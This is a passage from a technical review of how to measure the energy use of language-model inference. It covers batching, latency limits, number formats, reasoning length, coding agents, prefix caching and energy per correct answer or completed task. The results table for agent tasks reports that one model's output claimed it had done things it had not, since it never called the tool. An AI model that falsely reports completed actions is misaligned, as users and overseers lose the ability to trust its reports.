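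The latency limit can change a comparison between model sizes. Suppose the invented table describes a small model, and a larger model on the same chip takes 45 milliseconds and 0.60 J per token at batch size 32, and 110 milliseconds and 0.27 J per token at batch size 256. Without a limit, both models run at 256, and the larger one uses 1.8 times as much energy per token. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, and if no batch size in between is available, the larger model must run at 32 while the small one stays at 256, and the larger model uses four times as much energy per token.

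Which chip uses less energy can also depend on the latency limit. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the older H100 at latency limits of 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. Some of the exceptions came at the 50-millisecond limit. For example, one B200 could run Qwen3-30B-A3B within that limit only at a batch size of 64, while two H100s sharing the work could handle 128 and used less energy per token.

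Saturated tests provide little information about the time to first token. Yang and Armour's runs had a constant backlog, so about a third of the open requests were always waiting in a queue. This wait is fine for an overnight job, but a chat service needs spare capacity to answer promptly, so its energy per token will be higher than their figures.

### When a second chip saves energy

Splitting a model across several GPUs makes each step faster, but the GPUs have to exchange data at every step, and each GPU adds static power. In *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025) found that splitting Llama 3.1 8B across two GPUs, with one request at a time, cut total time by 40% and raised energy by 29%. Four GPUs cut total time by 61% and raised energy by 55%. At equal batch sizes, Chung and colleagues found that adding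 GPUs raised energy per token in every comparison on B200s and in 93% of those on H100s.

The result can reverse when memory limits the batch. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B is a mixture-of-experts model whose parameters take up about 61 gigabytes. One H100 has 80 gigabytes, which leaves 19 for the KV caches and the server's working space. A second H100 adds 80 gigabytes of memory but no more parameters, so the free space grows to 99 gigabytes, about five times as much. The possible batch grows even more, from 64 to 2,048, presumably because the working space takes up much of the original 19 gigabytes.

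The lowest energy per token that Chung and colleagues reached was 68% lower with two H100s than with one. If the second GPU doubles the total power, the pair must generate about six times as many tokens a second to use 0.32 times the energy per token (2 ÷ 0.32 = 6.25). At a batch size of 64 or less, the second GPU only increases energy use, and the full saving requires users to accept the inter-token latency at a batch size of 2,048. A single B200, which has 180 gigabytes of memory, already runs the model at a batch size of 3,072, so adding another saves no energy.

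Testing each model on the fewest GPUs that can hold it therefore tends to overstate the energy per token of models that only just fit. It is fairer to try several GPU counts for each model and compare the models' lowest energy per token within the latency limit.

### Number format

Quantisation means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits. FP8 saves memory compared with BF16, and recent GPUs can also do arithmetic faster in it. But the software also has to convert and rescale numbers as it goes, which takes extra work at every step. Chung and colleagues compared the two formats at equal batch sizes across several models and tasks. The changes in this table are for FP8 relative to BF16:

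| Batch size | Comparisons where FP8 used less energy | Median change in energy | Range | Median change in latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% | +13% to +56% | +7% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | −12% to +32% | −12% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | −29% to 0% | −11% |

In small batches, the GPU does too little arithmetic for the faster format to make up for the conversions. The table leaves out Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose FP8 version used more energy at every batch size. This happened because a limitation in vLLM at the time forced the FP8 version to divide its work among the GPUs less efficiently.

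The saving is larger under saturated serving. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of configurations that differed only in format. FP8 used less energy than BF16 in 27 of them, and 0.73 times as much on average. The mean score changed by −0.16 points (95% confidence interval −0.37 to +0.05), so any loss was too small to detect. The energy ratio was 0.69 on the RTX PRO 6000, 0.79 on the eight H100s and 0.84 on the RTX 5090, a consumer card.

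The saving is probably larger here because FP8 also frees memory for more simultaneous requests, which a comparison at equal batch sizes leaves out. Qwen3.8-27B takes up 52 gigabytes in BF16 and 29 in FP8. On a 96-gigabyte card, that leaves about 44 gigabytes for caches with BF16 and 67 with FP8, enough for about 50% more requests.

The energy saved by using fewer bits depends on how well the software and the chip support the format. When Delavande and colleagues used a popular add-on library to run models in an 8-bit integer format, decode often took two to three times as much energy per token as with 32-bit numbers, because the GPU spent its time launching many small conversion steps. *Towards Green AI* (2026), which compares several such libraries, also points to this overhead. By contrast, *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVFP4, a 4-bit format that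 the RTX 5090 supports directly, used 41% less energy than BF16 for Qwen3-8B with only eight simultaneous requests. The rule that low precision needs large batches holds for FP8 in the software that Chung and colleagues tested, but it may not hold for other formats.

### Optimisations that help only some workloads

The savings from other common optimisations also depend on the workload. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Fernandez and colleagues found that this cut energy use by up to 29% when requests were processed one at a time. At a batch size of 128, it raised energy use by 26%, because the GPU was already busy and checking wrong predictions added work.

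They also estimated how much energy vLLM would save over a plain research library on three records of real traffic: 73% for one set of short conversations, 72% for longer ones and 38% for code completion. In the code traffic, a typical request has a prompt of 1,930 tokens and an answer of 8, so nearly all the work is prefill, which uses the GPU well even without vLLM. The estimates assume that the server can sort requests by length and process them in the largest batches that fit, so they suit offline jobs better than live services. The benefit of compiling the model's code in advance depended on the chip, with efficiency improving by 30% on an A100 and by 2% on an RTX A6000.

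Operators can also slow the chip down, usually by capping its power. Ma and colleagues found that a cap does little for small batches because the GPU already draws less power than the cap allows. With one request at a time, caps from 280 to 700 watts changed throughput by less than 2%. Fixing the clock at a lower speed worked better, since a chip that is waiting for memory loses little by computing more slowly. This saved 20–32% of decode energy for answers of up to about 4,000 tokens, in most cases with almost no loss of speed. For large batches with long answers, a low power cap did take effect and cut the throughput of some models by up to 44%. Two laboratories with the same GPU can therefore get different results if their clock or power settings differ.

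### What a report has to state

Many papers don't report even the basic serving conditions. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, describes a survey that found 9,018 machine-learning papers in which researchers ran language models on their own machines. Of those that released no code, only about 36% named the serving engine, the program that runs the model. In the same survey, one reasoning model's score on a school mathematics test varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines, with everything else the same. The engine can therefore change both the energy used and the number of correct answers, which together determine energy per correct answer.

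For someone else to reproduce an energy figure, the report needs to give, besides the measurement boundary and the workload:

- the exact model version, its reasoning mode and its number format
- the serving engine, its version, and any optimisations such as speculative decoding
- the GPU model, the number of GPUs, how the model is divided among them, and the power and clock settings
- how requests arrived, and the batch size the server actually reached
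- the time to first token and the inter-token latency at that load

Batch size needs care because the setting in most servers is only a maximum. Yang and Armour give the limit for each platform, which is 256 requests on some and up to 1,024 on others, and explain that the engine lowers it for models that need more memory. They also name the low-level code that handles each number format. On the older RTX A6000, for example, the FP8 models store their parameters in 8 bits but compute in 16.

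Researchers should also report whether the server reuses earlier computation. Many engines use prefix caching, which keeps a prompt's KV cache in case another request begins with the same text. If a test repeats a prompt, the server skips most of the prefill after the first request. Ma and colleagues found that this can understate prefill energy by more than a factor of ten, so they turned the feature off and used a different prompt each time. Yang and Armour left it on, as a real service would, but cleared the stored caches between benchmarks.

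A usable statement can still be short. Chung and colleagues measured 0.209 J per token for Qwen3-32B in BF16, running on one B200 with vLLM 0.11.1 at a steady-state batch size of 128, for general conversation without reasoning and counting only GPU energy. At batch size 512, with everything else the same, the figure is 0.151 J. Someone choosing between the two settings for a chat service would also need the latency at each.

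## Choosing the workload and controlling answer length

The 0.151 J per token just quoted for Qwen3-32B comes from general conversation, where its answers averaged 627 tokens. Chung and colleagues also gave the model graduate-level science problems on the same chip, with thinking mode on. Its answers averaged 7,035 tokens, and energy per response rose from 95 J to 2,192 J. The task and the length of the answer can change a model's energy use more than a large change in its size.

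### One model on two workloads

| Qwen3-32B on one B200 | Conversation, thinking off | Science problems, thinking on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest batch size | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens | 11 |
| Energy per token at batch size 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J | 1.5 |
| Energy per token at the largest batch size | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
| Energy per response | 95 J (0.03 Wh) | 2,192 J (0.61 Wh) | 23 |

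Energy per response increases because there are 11 times as many tokens and each takes 2.1 times as much energy. Longer texts use 1.5 times as much energy per token at the same batch size, and the smaller batch accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4. Averaged over all the models in the study, a science problem took 25 times as much energy as a chat response (4,625 J against 184 J).

In the chat test by Delavande and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B used about 2.5 times as much energy per response as the 8B model. In Yang and Armour's benchmarks, energy per response was more strongly correlated with the number of tokens written than with the number of active parameters. The rank correlation was 0.70–0.79 for tokens and 0.28–0.52 for active parameters, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by energy or by the other quantity gives the same order.

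Token counts are still a poor substitute for measuring energy. Ranking by token count puts 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order, and of two Gemma models that wrote almost the same number of tokens, one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

### Why later tokens use more energy

As an answer gets longer, its KV cache grows, so each decode step moves more data and fewer requests fit in the batch. Qwen3-32B's cache takes up a quarter of a megabyte per token, or 1.8 gigabytes for a finished 7,035-token answer. Answers in a busy batch are about half written on average, so by a rough calculation 128 of them need about 118 gigabytes, slightly more than the 116 or so that a B200 has left after loading the parameters.

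Yang and Armour measured the effect in four thinking models allowed to write up to 128,000 tokens. Between the first 8,000 tokens of output and the last, energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9. Throughput fell to 19–46% of its starting value, while the GPUs still drew 78–94% of their starting power. The number of answers in progress fell to 19–37% of its starting value, while the caches kept the memory nearly full. This suggests that the batches shrank because of a lack of memory rather than a lack of requests.

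The effect is much weaker when memory isn't scarce. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on an A100, in batches of at most eight. Lengthening the context from 128 to 1,800 tokens raised decode energy per token by 17–18% in the two models whose attention heads (the parts that relate each token to earlier ones) each store their own keys and values. In the other two, whose heads share keys and values, it rose by 3–4%.

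Very short answers have the opposite problem, because the energy used to process the prompt is spread over few output tokens. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on an H200 with 4,096-token prompts in batches of 16. Increasing the output from 10 to 512 tokens cut energy per token from 7.46 to 0.72 J, but raised the energy of the whole batch about fivefold, from 1.19 to 5.93 kJ, or from 74 to 371 J per response.

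### The SIMPLE law

*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one formula. It gives the GPU energy of one response, in joules, from the number of input tokens (n_in), the number of output tokens (n_out) and three features of the model. These are its number of layers L, its width d (how many numbers represent each token inside the model), and the ratio R of key–value heads to query heads, which is 1 when each query head has its own key–value head.

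E = θ₁ d² L n_in + θ₂ d L R (n_in n_out + n_out²/2) + (θ₀ + θ₃ d L) n_out

- The first term is prefill, which grows in proportion to the prompt.
- The second is the cost of reading the KV cache. The cache holds the prompt plus everything written so far, and adding up its size over all the decode steps gives the expression in brackets.
- The third is the rest of the computation for the next token, which is the same at every step.

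The fitted constants are θ₀ = −1.866 × 10⁻³, θ₁ = 3.308 × 10⁻¹¹, θ₂ = 1.041 × 10⁻⁹ and θ₃ = 2.020 × 10⁻⁷. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096, 32 layers and a ratio of 1/4, so its prefill takes 0.0178 J per input token. With a 1,000-token prompt, the formula gives:

| Output tokens | Prefill | KV cache | Next token | Energy per response | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 18 J | 12 J | 7 J | 37 J | 0.12 J |
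| 1,000 | 18 J | 51 J | 25 J | 94 J | 0.09 J |
| 4,000 | 18 J | 409 J | 98 J | 526 J | 0.13 J |

Energy per token is lowest at an output length of √(2θ₁ d n_in / θ₂R), here about 1,020 tokens, but energy per response rises with every additional output token.

The team fitted the constants to 13 dense models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on a single H100 under heavy load. Prompts and answers each ranged from 64 to 4,096 tokens, in 49 combinations. The average error in energy per token was 12% on the data used for the fit and 13% for a model left out of the fit. Two earlier formulas that also use one set of constants for all models had errors of 38% and 41% on the same data. A formula fitted separately to each model had an error of 1.8%, but it requires measuring each model first.

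The law doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models or models split across several GPUs, and it has no term for batch size. Its constants therefore include the effect of one particular server setup. The law is most useful for seeing how energy changes with length and for making rough estimates within the tested range.

### What instruction tuning does to length

Instruction tuning can save energy without changing a model's size, because untuned models tend to keep writing after they have answered. In *La Leaderboard*, Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues (2025) tested 50 models on 66 sets of tasks in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Tuned models tended to use less energy than their base versions, which the team attributes to base models being wordier. The tuned Gemma 2 9B used a third of the energy of its base version. It scored higher in Spanish and slightly higher in Basque, but lower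 in Catalan and Galician.

This is evidence about energy per response, since both versions have the same number of parameters and should use about the same energy per token. The size of the saving depends on the tasks, and in 59% of them the test software only compared the probabilities of fixed answer options, so wordiness made no difference. The team also ran one request at a time on two H100s, and the saving on a busy server could be larger or smaller.

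Further training can also lengthen answers, because developers use it to teach models to reason at length. Tuned models now differ widely in how much they write. In Yang and Armour's tests, the wordiest tenth of configurations wrote at least 6 to 14 times as many tokens per attempt as the briefest tenth, depending on the platform.

### Thinking mode on and off

Many models let the user turn thinking mode on or off, so researchers can measure its effect with the same parameters and hardware. Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs, each consisting of a model with thinking on and the same model with thinking off. Thinking multiplied the energy needed to run the benchmarks once by 3.7 on average and raised the mean score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100. In eight pairs, the model scored lower with thinking on.

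The gain from thinking depended mostly on the model family. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points and GLM models 12.0, while Qwen models lost 0.7. Scores fell in eight of the 14 Qwen pairs and in no others. Models that scored well without thinking tended to gain less.

In each of the three hardware classes, the highest-scoring configuration had thinking on, but a configuration with thinking off scored within five points of it while using a sixth to a quarter of the energy. Of the 21 configurations on the Pareto frontiers, 15 had thinking off.

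These averages mix easy and hard benchmarks, and thinking can make a much larger difference on hard ones. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues took published scores on competition mathematics problems at several reasoning lengths and estimated the energy with their formula. For Qwen3-1.7B:

| Tokens written | Problems solved | Estimated energy per response | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
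| 2,048 | 3% | 89 J | 3.0 kJ |
| 4,063 | 14% | 299 J | 2.1 kJ |
| 6,978 | 27% | 817 J | 3.0 kJ |
| 11,896 | 46% | 2,265 J | 4.9 kJ |

Going from 2,048 to 4,063 tokens lowers the energy per correct answer, because the model solves almost five times as many problems for about three times the energy. Beyond 4,063 tokens, the model keeps improving, but each correct answer takes more energy. The two longest answers in the table are outside the range for which the team tested the formula, so their energy figures are less certain. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured three reasoning models with limits of 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens. They too found that the most accurate setting doesn't always give the most accuracy per joule, and that the best setting varies with the model and the task.

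### Fixed lengths and output caps

A tester can control answer length in two ways. The first is to make every answer the same length. Vellaisamy and colleagues did this by ignoring the token that normally ends an answer, so each request produced exactly the number of tokens they wanted. This works well for comparing energy per token, but it can't show energy per response in normal use because it removes differences in how much the models would normally write.

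The second way is to let each model stop on its own, with a cap on output to prevent endless answers. Yang and Armour used caps of 32,000 tokens for science, coding and competition mathematics, 16,000 for general knowledge and easier mathematics, 8,000 for following instructions, and 4,000 per turn for tool use. A model that reaches the cap before answering has used energy for every token and still scores zero.

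Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems with 10,000 tokens each and needs 40,000 tokens for each of the other 30. With a cap of 32,000 tokens per answer, it writes 1.66 million tokens and gets 70 answers right, or about 23,700 tokens per correct answer. With a cap of 40,000, it writes 1.9 million tokens and gets all 100 right, or 19,000 per correct answer. If energy per token stays about the same, the higher cap uses more energy in total but less per correct answer. If the model were instead repeating itself on those 30 problems without getting closer to a solution, the higher cap would use more energy without producing more correct answers.

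Truncation explains part of the disappointing result for thinking mode. Turning thinking on raised the share of cut-off answers in Yang and Armour's tests from 3% to 17%. For the four Qwen configurations that lost the most points, the share was 25–62%. If their cut-off answers had been right as often as their completed ones, these configurations would have scored 78–88. That assumption is optimistic, because models tend to write most on the hardest problems. The factor of 3.7 also depends on the length caps, since higher caps would have let the thinking configurations use more energy.

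Yang and Armour then ran four thinking configurations again with caps above 32,000 tokens. Scores rose by 7–25 points on competition mathematics and by 6–21 points on coding, and energy use was 1.1 to 6.1 times as high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved from last to first of the four on the mathematics test. In the final doubling of the cap, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning used 1 Wh for each additional mathematics point, while GLM-5.3-Flash used 239 Wh.

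A ranking of thinking models therefore applies only to the length cap used in the test. Someone choosing a model for a service should test the candidates with the cap the service will use and report how many answers reached it. If one model reaches the cap much more often than another, running both again with a higher cap will show whether their ranking changes.

### Agents and their repeated prompts

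An agent calls the model after every step and sends it the whole history each time, including the instructions, the earlier commands and their results. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts with about 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before the user types anything. As the history grows, the model reads more at each turn. In 23 long coding sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) analyses, the cached text read per turn rose from an average of 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last, while the amount written per turn hardly changed.

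Agents process far more input tokens than they generate. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares agents built on eight models with two simpler uses, chatting about code and answering a single question about it. The agents used many more tokens, and input accounted for most of the difference.

If an agent makes 20 calls, starting with a 20,000-token prompt that grows by 5,000 tokens per call, the last prompt is 115,000 tokens long, but the 20 prompts total 1.35 million tokens. More than 90% of that total is text the model has already processed, and prefix caching lets the server reuse the earlier computation.

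*Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) provides measurements of what this saves. They come from a coding agent on an A100, using a model with 3 billion active parameters. On average, a new input token took 30.5 millijoules, a cached one 1.36 and an output token 967. If the agent in the example writes 250 tokens per call, these values give:

| | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 3.5 kJ | 41.2 kJ |
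| Cached input | 1.7 kJ | none |
| Output | 4.8 kJ | 4.8 kJ |
| Total | 10.0 kJ (2.8 Wh) | 46.0 kJ (12.8 Wh) |

Caching cuts the total by 78% in this case. The saving is probably larger for long prompts, because the energy of processing new text grows faster than its length. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) reports measurements on a GB10 with prompts of up to 32,672 tokens. At that length, the part of the energy that grows with the square of the prompt's length is about 830 J when nothing is cached. The fit for cached prompts is a straight line that adds only about 75 J over the same length.

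### What SIMPLE predicts for an agent's request

Even with prefix caching, decoding still uses energy to read the KV cache. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimated this energy for Llama 3.1 8B from traffic records of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The median agent request had 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 of them cached, and 247 output tokens. The baseline is a request with only the 5,000 new tokens as its prompt and the same output.

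| Energy per request | 5,000-token prompt | 68,000 tokens, no caching | 68,000 tokens, 63,000 cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 89 J | 1,208 J | 89 J |
| KV cache | 43 J | 574 J | 574 J |
| Next token | 6 J | 6 J | 6 J |
| Total | 138 J | 1,788 J | 669 J |
| Ratio | 1 | 13.0 | 4.8 |

The baseline is much longer than an ordinary chat request. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 100, the formula gives 24 J. The agent's request takes about 75 times that much energy without caching and 28 times with it. These figures are for a single call, and an agent makes many calls.

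The estimate extrapolates far beyond the 4,096-token prompts used to fit the formula, but its figure for reading the KV cache still seems plausible. A 68,000-token cache takes up 8.9 gigabytes for this model, so an H100 can hold about seven of them beside the parameters. Reading the caches and parameters takes about 23 milliseconds at the chip's 3.35 terabytes a second. At an assumed 600 watts, each step uses about 14 J to generate one token for each of the seven requests, or 2 J per token. The formula gives 2.35 J for one more token.

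The prefill figure is probably too low because the formula leaves out the part of prefill that grows with the square of the prompt length. By the team's count of arithmetic operations, at 4,096 tokens this part is about a fifth as large as the part the formula includes, but at 68,000 tokens it is about three times as large. The same omission affects the cached request, because the model still has to relate each new token to the whole history. The ratios of 13.0 and 4.8 are therefore rough estimates and may be too low.

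The sources also differ on how much energy caching saves. A cached input token takes about 4% as much energy as a new one in the A100 measurements, but about 32% in the SIMPLE estimate, which includes the energy used to read the cached token during decode. Some of the gap must come from the different models and servers. The gap matters a great deal for real sessions, where nearly all the tokens are cached.

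### Energy in real coding sessions

Direct measurements exist only for models that people can run themselves. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion active parameters, running on a consumer device, used about 3.0 Wh for a failed attempt at a programming task. An attempt could take 50 to 60 calls and up to ten minutes. A failed attempt at a question that required a web search used 0.35 Wh.

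A server uses far more energy per agent when it runs only one at a time. The two-GPU server that Luo and colleagues tested used about 23 Wh per minute of work. That figure covers the whole machine, which could have served many agents at once.

These two studies also differ on when a task uses the most energy. Luo and colleagues found that energy per turn tended to rise as a task went on, in line with the duration of each turn. *AgentStop* attributes most of the energy to the first ten steps, but gives the share as nearly 60% in one place and 80% in another. The studies may differ because the *AgentStop* agent read most of the new text early, but their setups are too different to be sure.

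For commercial agents, users can count the tokens but have to estimate the energy. Couch's median Claude Code session had 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens. Couch estimates that it used 41 Wh, and that a median working day, with two or three agents running at once, used 1,300 Wh. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* covers eight weeks of another heavy user's logs, in which 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. The estimated total is 170 kWh (range 70 to 330), or about 150 Wh per typed prompt. The estimate for the median session is about 600 Wh.

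The two session figures differ by a factor of 15, but the second user's median session also had about 17 times as many tokens, so the estimates per million tokens are close, at about 70 and 60 Wh. This agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because both assume that a cached token takes a tenth as much energy as a new one, the same ratio as in Anthropic's prices. Cached tokens made up 96% of the total in the eight-week record, so this assumption largely determines the result. The Climate Brink also tried ratios of 1% and 25%, which produce much of the stated range.

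A coding session uses far more energy than a chat response. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a 2026 study from Microsoft, puts the median query to a large, well-run service at 0.31 Wh. It estimates that long reasoning or agent queries use more than ten times as much, because they produce more tokens and reduce the number of requests the hardware can process at once.

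Anyone repeating such a count should check the logs for duplicates. Claude Code can write several lines for a single model call, each with the full token count, and adding them all up would have made the eight-week total about 2.2 times too high. Reporting new input, cached input and output tokens separately also lets others recalculate the energy when better values become available. A session total still doesn't measure energy per completed task, because it doesn't show whether the agent finished its work.

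## Choosing the unit: token, response, correct answer or completed task

Comparing models requires dividing the total energy of a session or benchmark run by the amount of work done, counted in tokens, responses, correct answers or completed tasks.

### What each unit counts

Energy per token works well for comparing chips or server settings on texts of fixed length. For comparing models it has an odd property, which is that writing more can lower it. Vellaisamy and colleagues explain this by splitting the energy of a batch into a fixed part, mostly for reading the prompts, and a part that grows with every decode step:

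energy of the batch = fixed energy + output tokens per answer × energy per step

The totals quoted earlier for their batch of 16 long prompts imply about 1,096 J of fixed energy plus 9.4 J per step. The fixed energy adds 6.9 J per token to a 10-token answer but only 0.13 J per token to a 512-token answer, so longer answers look more efficient per token even though they use more energy in total.

Energy per token also depends on how a model family splits text into tokens. If a tokenizer produces 20% more tokens for the same text and total energy is unchanged, energy per token is 17% lower.

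Energy per response avoids both problems, but it treats a wrong answer like a right one, so a model that stops early without solving the problem looks efficient. With agents, it is also unclear what counts as a response. *Energy per Successful Goal* follows an agent that failed twice on a logic problem and solved it on the third attempt. The three attempts used 487 J over 21 model calls, an average of 23 J per call. The successful attempt alone used 159 J.

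Energy per correct answer depends heavily on the questions. In Yang and Armour's tests, the median was 0.12 Wh per correct answer for following instructions and 5.9 Wh for coding. A model that answers the easy questions briefly and fails quickly on the hard ones will do well by this measure.

With energy per completed task, it matters what "completed" means, because an agent can finish without succeeding. The team behind *Energy per Successful Goal* ran four models on 30 conversations that require tool calls, using a GB10 and subtracting its idle power:

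| Model | Finished | Passed the check | Energy per attempted goal | Energy per finished goal | Energy per successful goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 96% | 86% | 983 J | 1,029 J | 1,145 J |
| Granite 8B | 100% | 0% | 1,860 J | 1,860 J | undefined |
| gpt-oss 20B | 96% | 78% | 2,223 J | 2,322 J | 2,834 J |
| Mistral Small 24B | 100% | 76% | 3,458 J | 3,458 J | 4,546 J |

Granite ranks second if we count finished goals, although it solved none. In the cases the team checked by hand, it had written its tool calls as ordinary text, or its output said it had done something when it had not called the tool. Only the last column gives the energy per task that someone has verified as completed.

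### From energy per token to energy per completed task

Abkin and colleagues connect the units with an identity. Over all attempts at a task, failures included, let I be the energy used during model calls, O the energy of the whole task with its tools and waiting time, T the number of output tokens and S the number of completed tasks. Then

O/S = (I/T) × (T/S) × (O/I)

because I and T cancel. In words, energy per completed task is energy per token, times tokens per completed task, times the ratio of whole-task energy to model-call energy. The middle term also equals the average tokens per attempt divided by the success rate p, so it rises when attempts get longer and when more of them fail.

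To compare two configurations, divide each term for one by the same term for the other. This gives a break-even rule. A configuration that saves energy per token also saves energy per completed task only if

(ratio of tokens per completed task) × (ratio of O/I) < 1 ÷ (ratio of energy per token)

A configuration that uses 20% less energy per token can process up to 25% more tokens without using more energy in total, if the ratio of output to input tokens stays the same. The same calculation applies to any two configurations, including a small model and a large one.

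Failures enter in a way that is easy to underestimate. For every success there are (1 − p)/p failures, so

energy per completed task = energy of a successful attempt + energy of a failed attempt × (1 − p)/p

Suppose a successful attempt uses 2 kJ and a failed one 3 kJ, since failing agents often keep trying until they reach a limit:

| Success rate | Failed attempts per completed task | Energy per completed task |
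|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.3 kJ |
| 50% | 1 | 5 kJ |
| 25% | 3 | 11 kJ |
| 10% | 9 | 29 kJ |
| 5% | 19 | 59 kJ |

If the energy per attempt stays the same, raising the success rate from 5% to 10% halves the energy per completed task, while raising it from 90% to 95% saves only about 5%. Energy per completed task therefore depends mostly on the length of each attempt when tasks are easy and on the success rate when they are hard.

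*Energy per Successful Goal* measured the energy added by failures by forcing an agent's attempts to time out. On reasoning problems, each failed attempt added 0.91 to 1.08 times the energy of a goal that succeeded on the first attempt, while energy per model call changed by less than 15%. On tool goals, a call left waiting for its timeout could use more than four times the energy of a goal that succeeded on the first attempt.

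The same paper uses the break-even rule to determine when an agent is worth its energy. If an agent uses ten times as much energy per attempt as a single model call, it can use less energy per successful goal only where the single call fails more than 90% of the time. On one school mathematics problem, both approaches gave the right answer. The single call wrote 130 tokens and used 142 J, while the agent planned, solved the problem twice and wrote a final answer, using 778 tokens and 853 J in total. Across 41 comparisons in which both approaches succeeded at least ten times, the agent used between 1.8 and 51 times as much energy per successful goal. The agent used less energy per successful goal in all four comparisons on an exact calculation, because it used a calculator and the single call almost always got the answer wrong.

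### Two number formats on 29 agent tasks

People often assume that a model quantised to 4 bits needs less energy per task than an 8-bit version because it usually needs less per token. Abkin and colleagues at Texas A&M University built their identity to test this assumption. They compared the two formats for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3.3 billion active parameters, and Devstral Small 2, a dense 24-billion-parameter coding model. Each model ran on one A100 GPU with the serving program llama.cpp, handling one request at a time.

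The 29 tasks fall into six families: answering questions from a sales database (6 tasks), repairing data (2), fitting regressions with a supplied tool (2), processing data (4), writing functions (6) and fixing bugs in a software library (9). An automatic check, hidden from the agent, tested whether each attempt succeeded. In the main experiment, the team ran Qwen 11 times on each task in each format. They then repeated all 29 tasks with higher limits on turns and context, using both Qwen and Devstral.

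Averaged over the tasks, the 4-bit versions used 6–16% less energy per token. One database task, which the team calls the business query, shows how that saving can disappear. It asks for the number of transactions and the net amount for each group of customers. With a million rows of data, both formats of Qwen completed the task in all ten attempts they compared:

| Business query, one million rows | 4-bit relative to 8-bit |
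|---|---|
| Energy per token | 0.86 |
| Tokens per completed task | 1.59 |
| Whole-task energy ÷ model-call energy | 0.94 |
| Energy per completed task | 0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 ≈ 1.29 |

The 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token but wrote 59% more tokens, an average of 430 against 271, and so used 29% more energy per completed task. The saving per token would offset an increase of only about 16% in tokens, or 24% after including the factor of 0.94 that Abkin and colleagues call the boundary factor. This factor is below 1, probably because the database work took about the same energy in both formats and so made up a smaller share of the 4-bit total.

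The 4-bit model used extra tokens for minor reasons. In six of the ten attempts, it submitted a correct answer without the final closing brace, so the agent software rejected the answer and the model had to submit again. In three others, the model described its plan before each step.

The worst case was the same query on a smaller database of 8,192 rows, where the 4-bit model took eight turns instead of three and used 3.5 times as much energy per completed task. Across all database tasks in the main experiment, the 4-bit model had a missing or malformed tool call in 27 of 60 attempts, compared with 3 of 60 for the 8-bit model. The 4-bit model submitted a wrong answer in 20 attempts and the 8-bit model in 6.

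Reversals this clear were uncommon. In the main experiment, both formats completed 23 of the tasks at least three times, and on ten of those the format with the lower energy per token used more energy per completed task. But random variation alone would produce about 8.6 such reversals. Only three were larger than the variation between runs, and the other two sets of runs also had three each. On these tasks, choosing the format with the lower energy per token raised the energy per completed task by a median of 66%. When the team identified such tasks from half of the runs and measured the increase on the other half, it fell to 31–45% for Qwen. For Devstral, the choice between 8-bit and 4-bit made this way held up in only two of five cases.

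Most of this is not visible in averages over all tasks. In the main experiment, the 4-bit version used 17% more energy per completed task on average, and in the other two sets of runs it used 8% less. The limits on the agent also mattered. When the team raised the maximum from 24 turns to 250 and gave Qwen four times as much context, the 4-bit version fixed 45 bugs in 89 attempts and the 8-bit version fixed 26.

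Some of the penalty arises because the software rejects output with small errors, such as a missing brace. Repairing these errors automatically would save the 4-bit model many of its extra turns. A busy server would also use less energy per token than this setup, which handles one request at a time, and the saving from 4-bit might be larger or smaller there. Neither point affects the identity behind the break-even rule, so a developer can apply the rule using only the per-token saving and the token counts in the agent's logs.

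### Why one ratio is not enough

Yang and Armour warn that a ratio of score to energy can favour weak models. Suppose one model uses 500 J per question and answers 80% correctly, while another uses 50 J per question and answers 20% correctly. The first uses 625 J per correct answer and the second 250 J, so the second ranks as more efficient even though four out of five of its answers are wrong.

A weak model can make up for its wrong answers by retrying if each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success. But if it always solves the same fifth of the questions and never the rest, retrying won't produce the missing answers. The average is the same in both cases.

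Energy per correct answer also becomes unstable when a model rarely succeeds. Yang and Armour's competition mathematics test consists of 240 attempts. For a configuration with one correct answer, the figure is the energy used by all 240 attempts, and a second correct answer, even a lucky one, would halve it. Results on that test ranged from 0.54 to 815 Wh per correct answer, but the maximum fell to 50 Wh when they excluded configurations with less than 5% correct.

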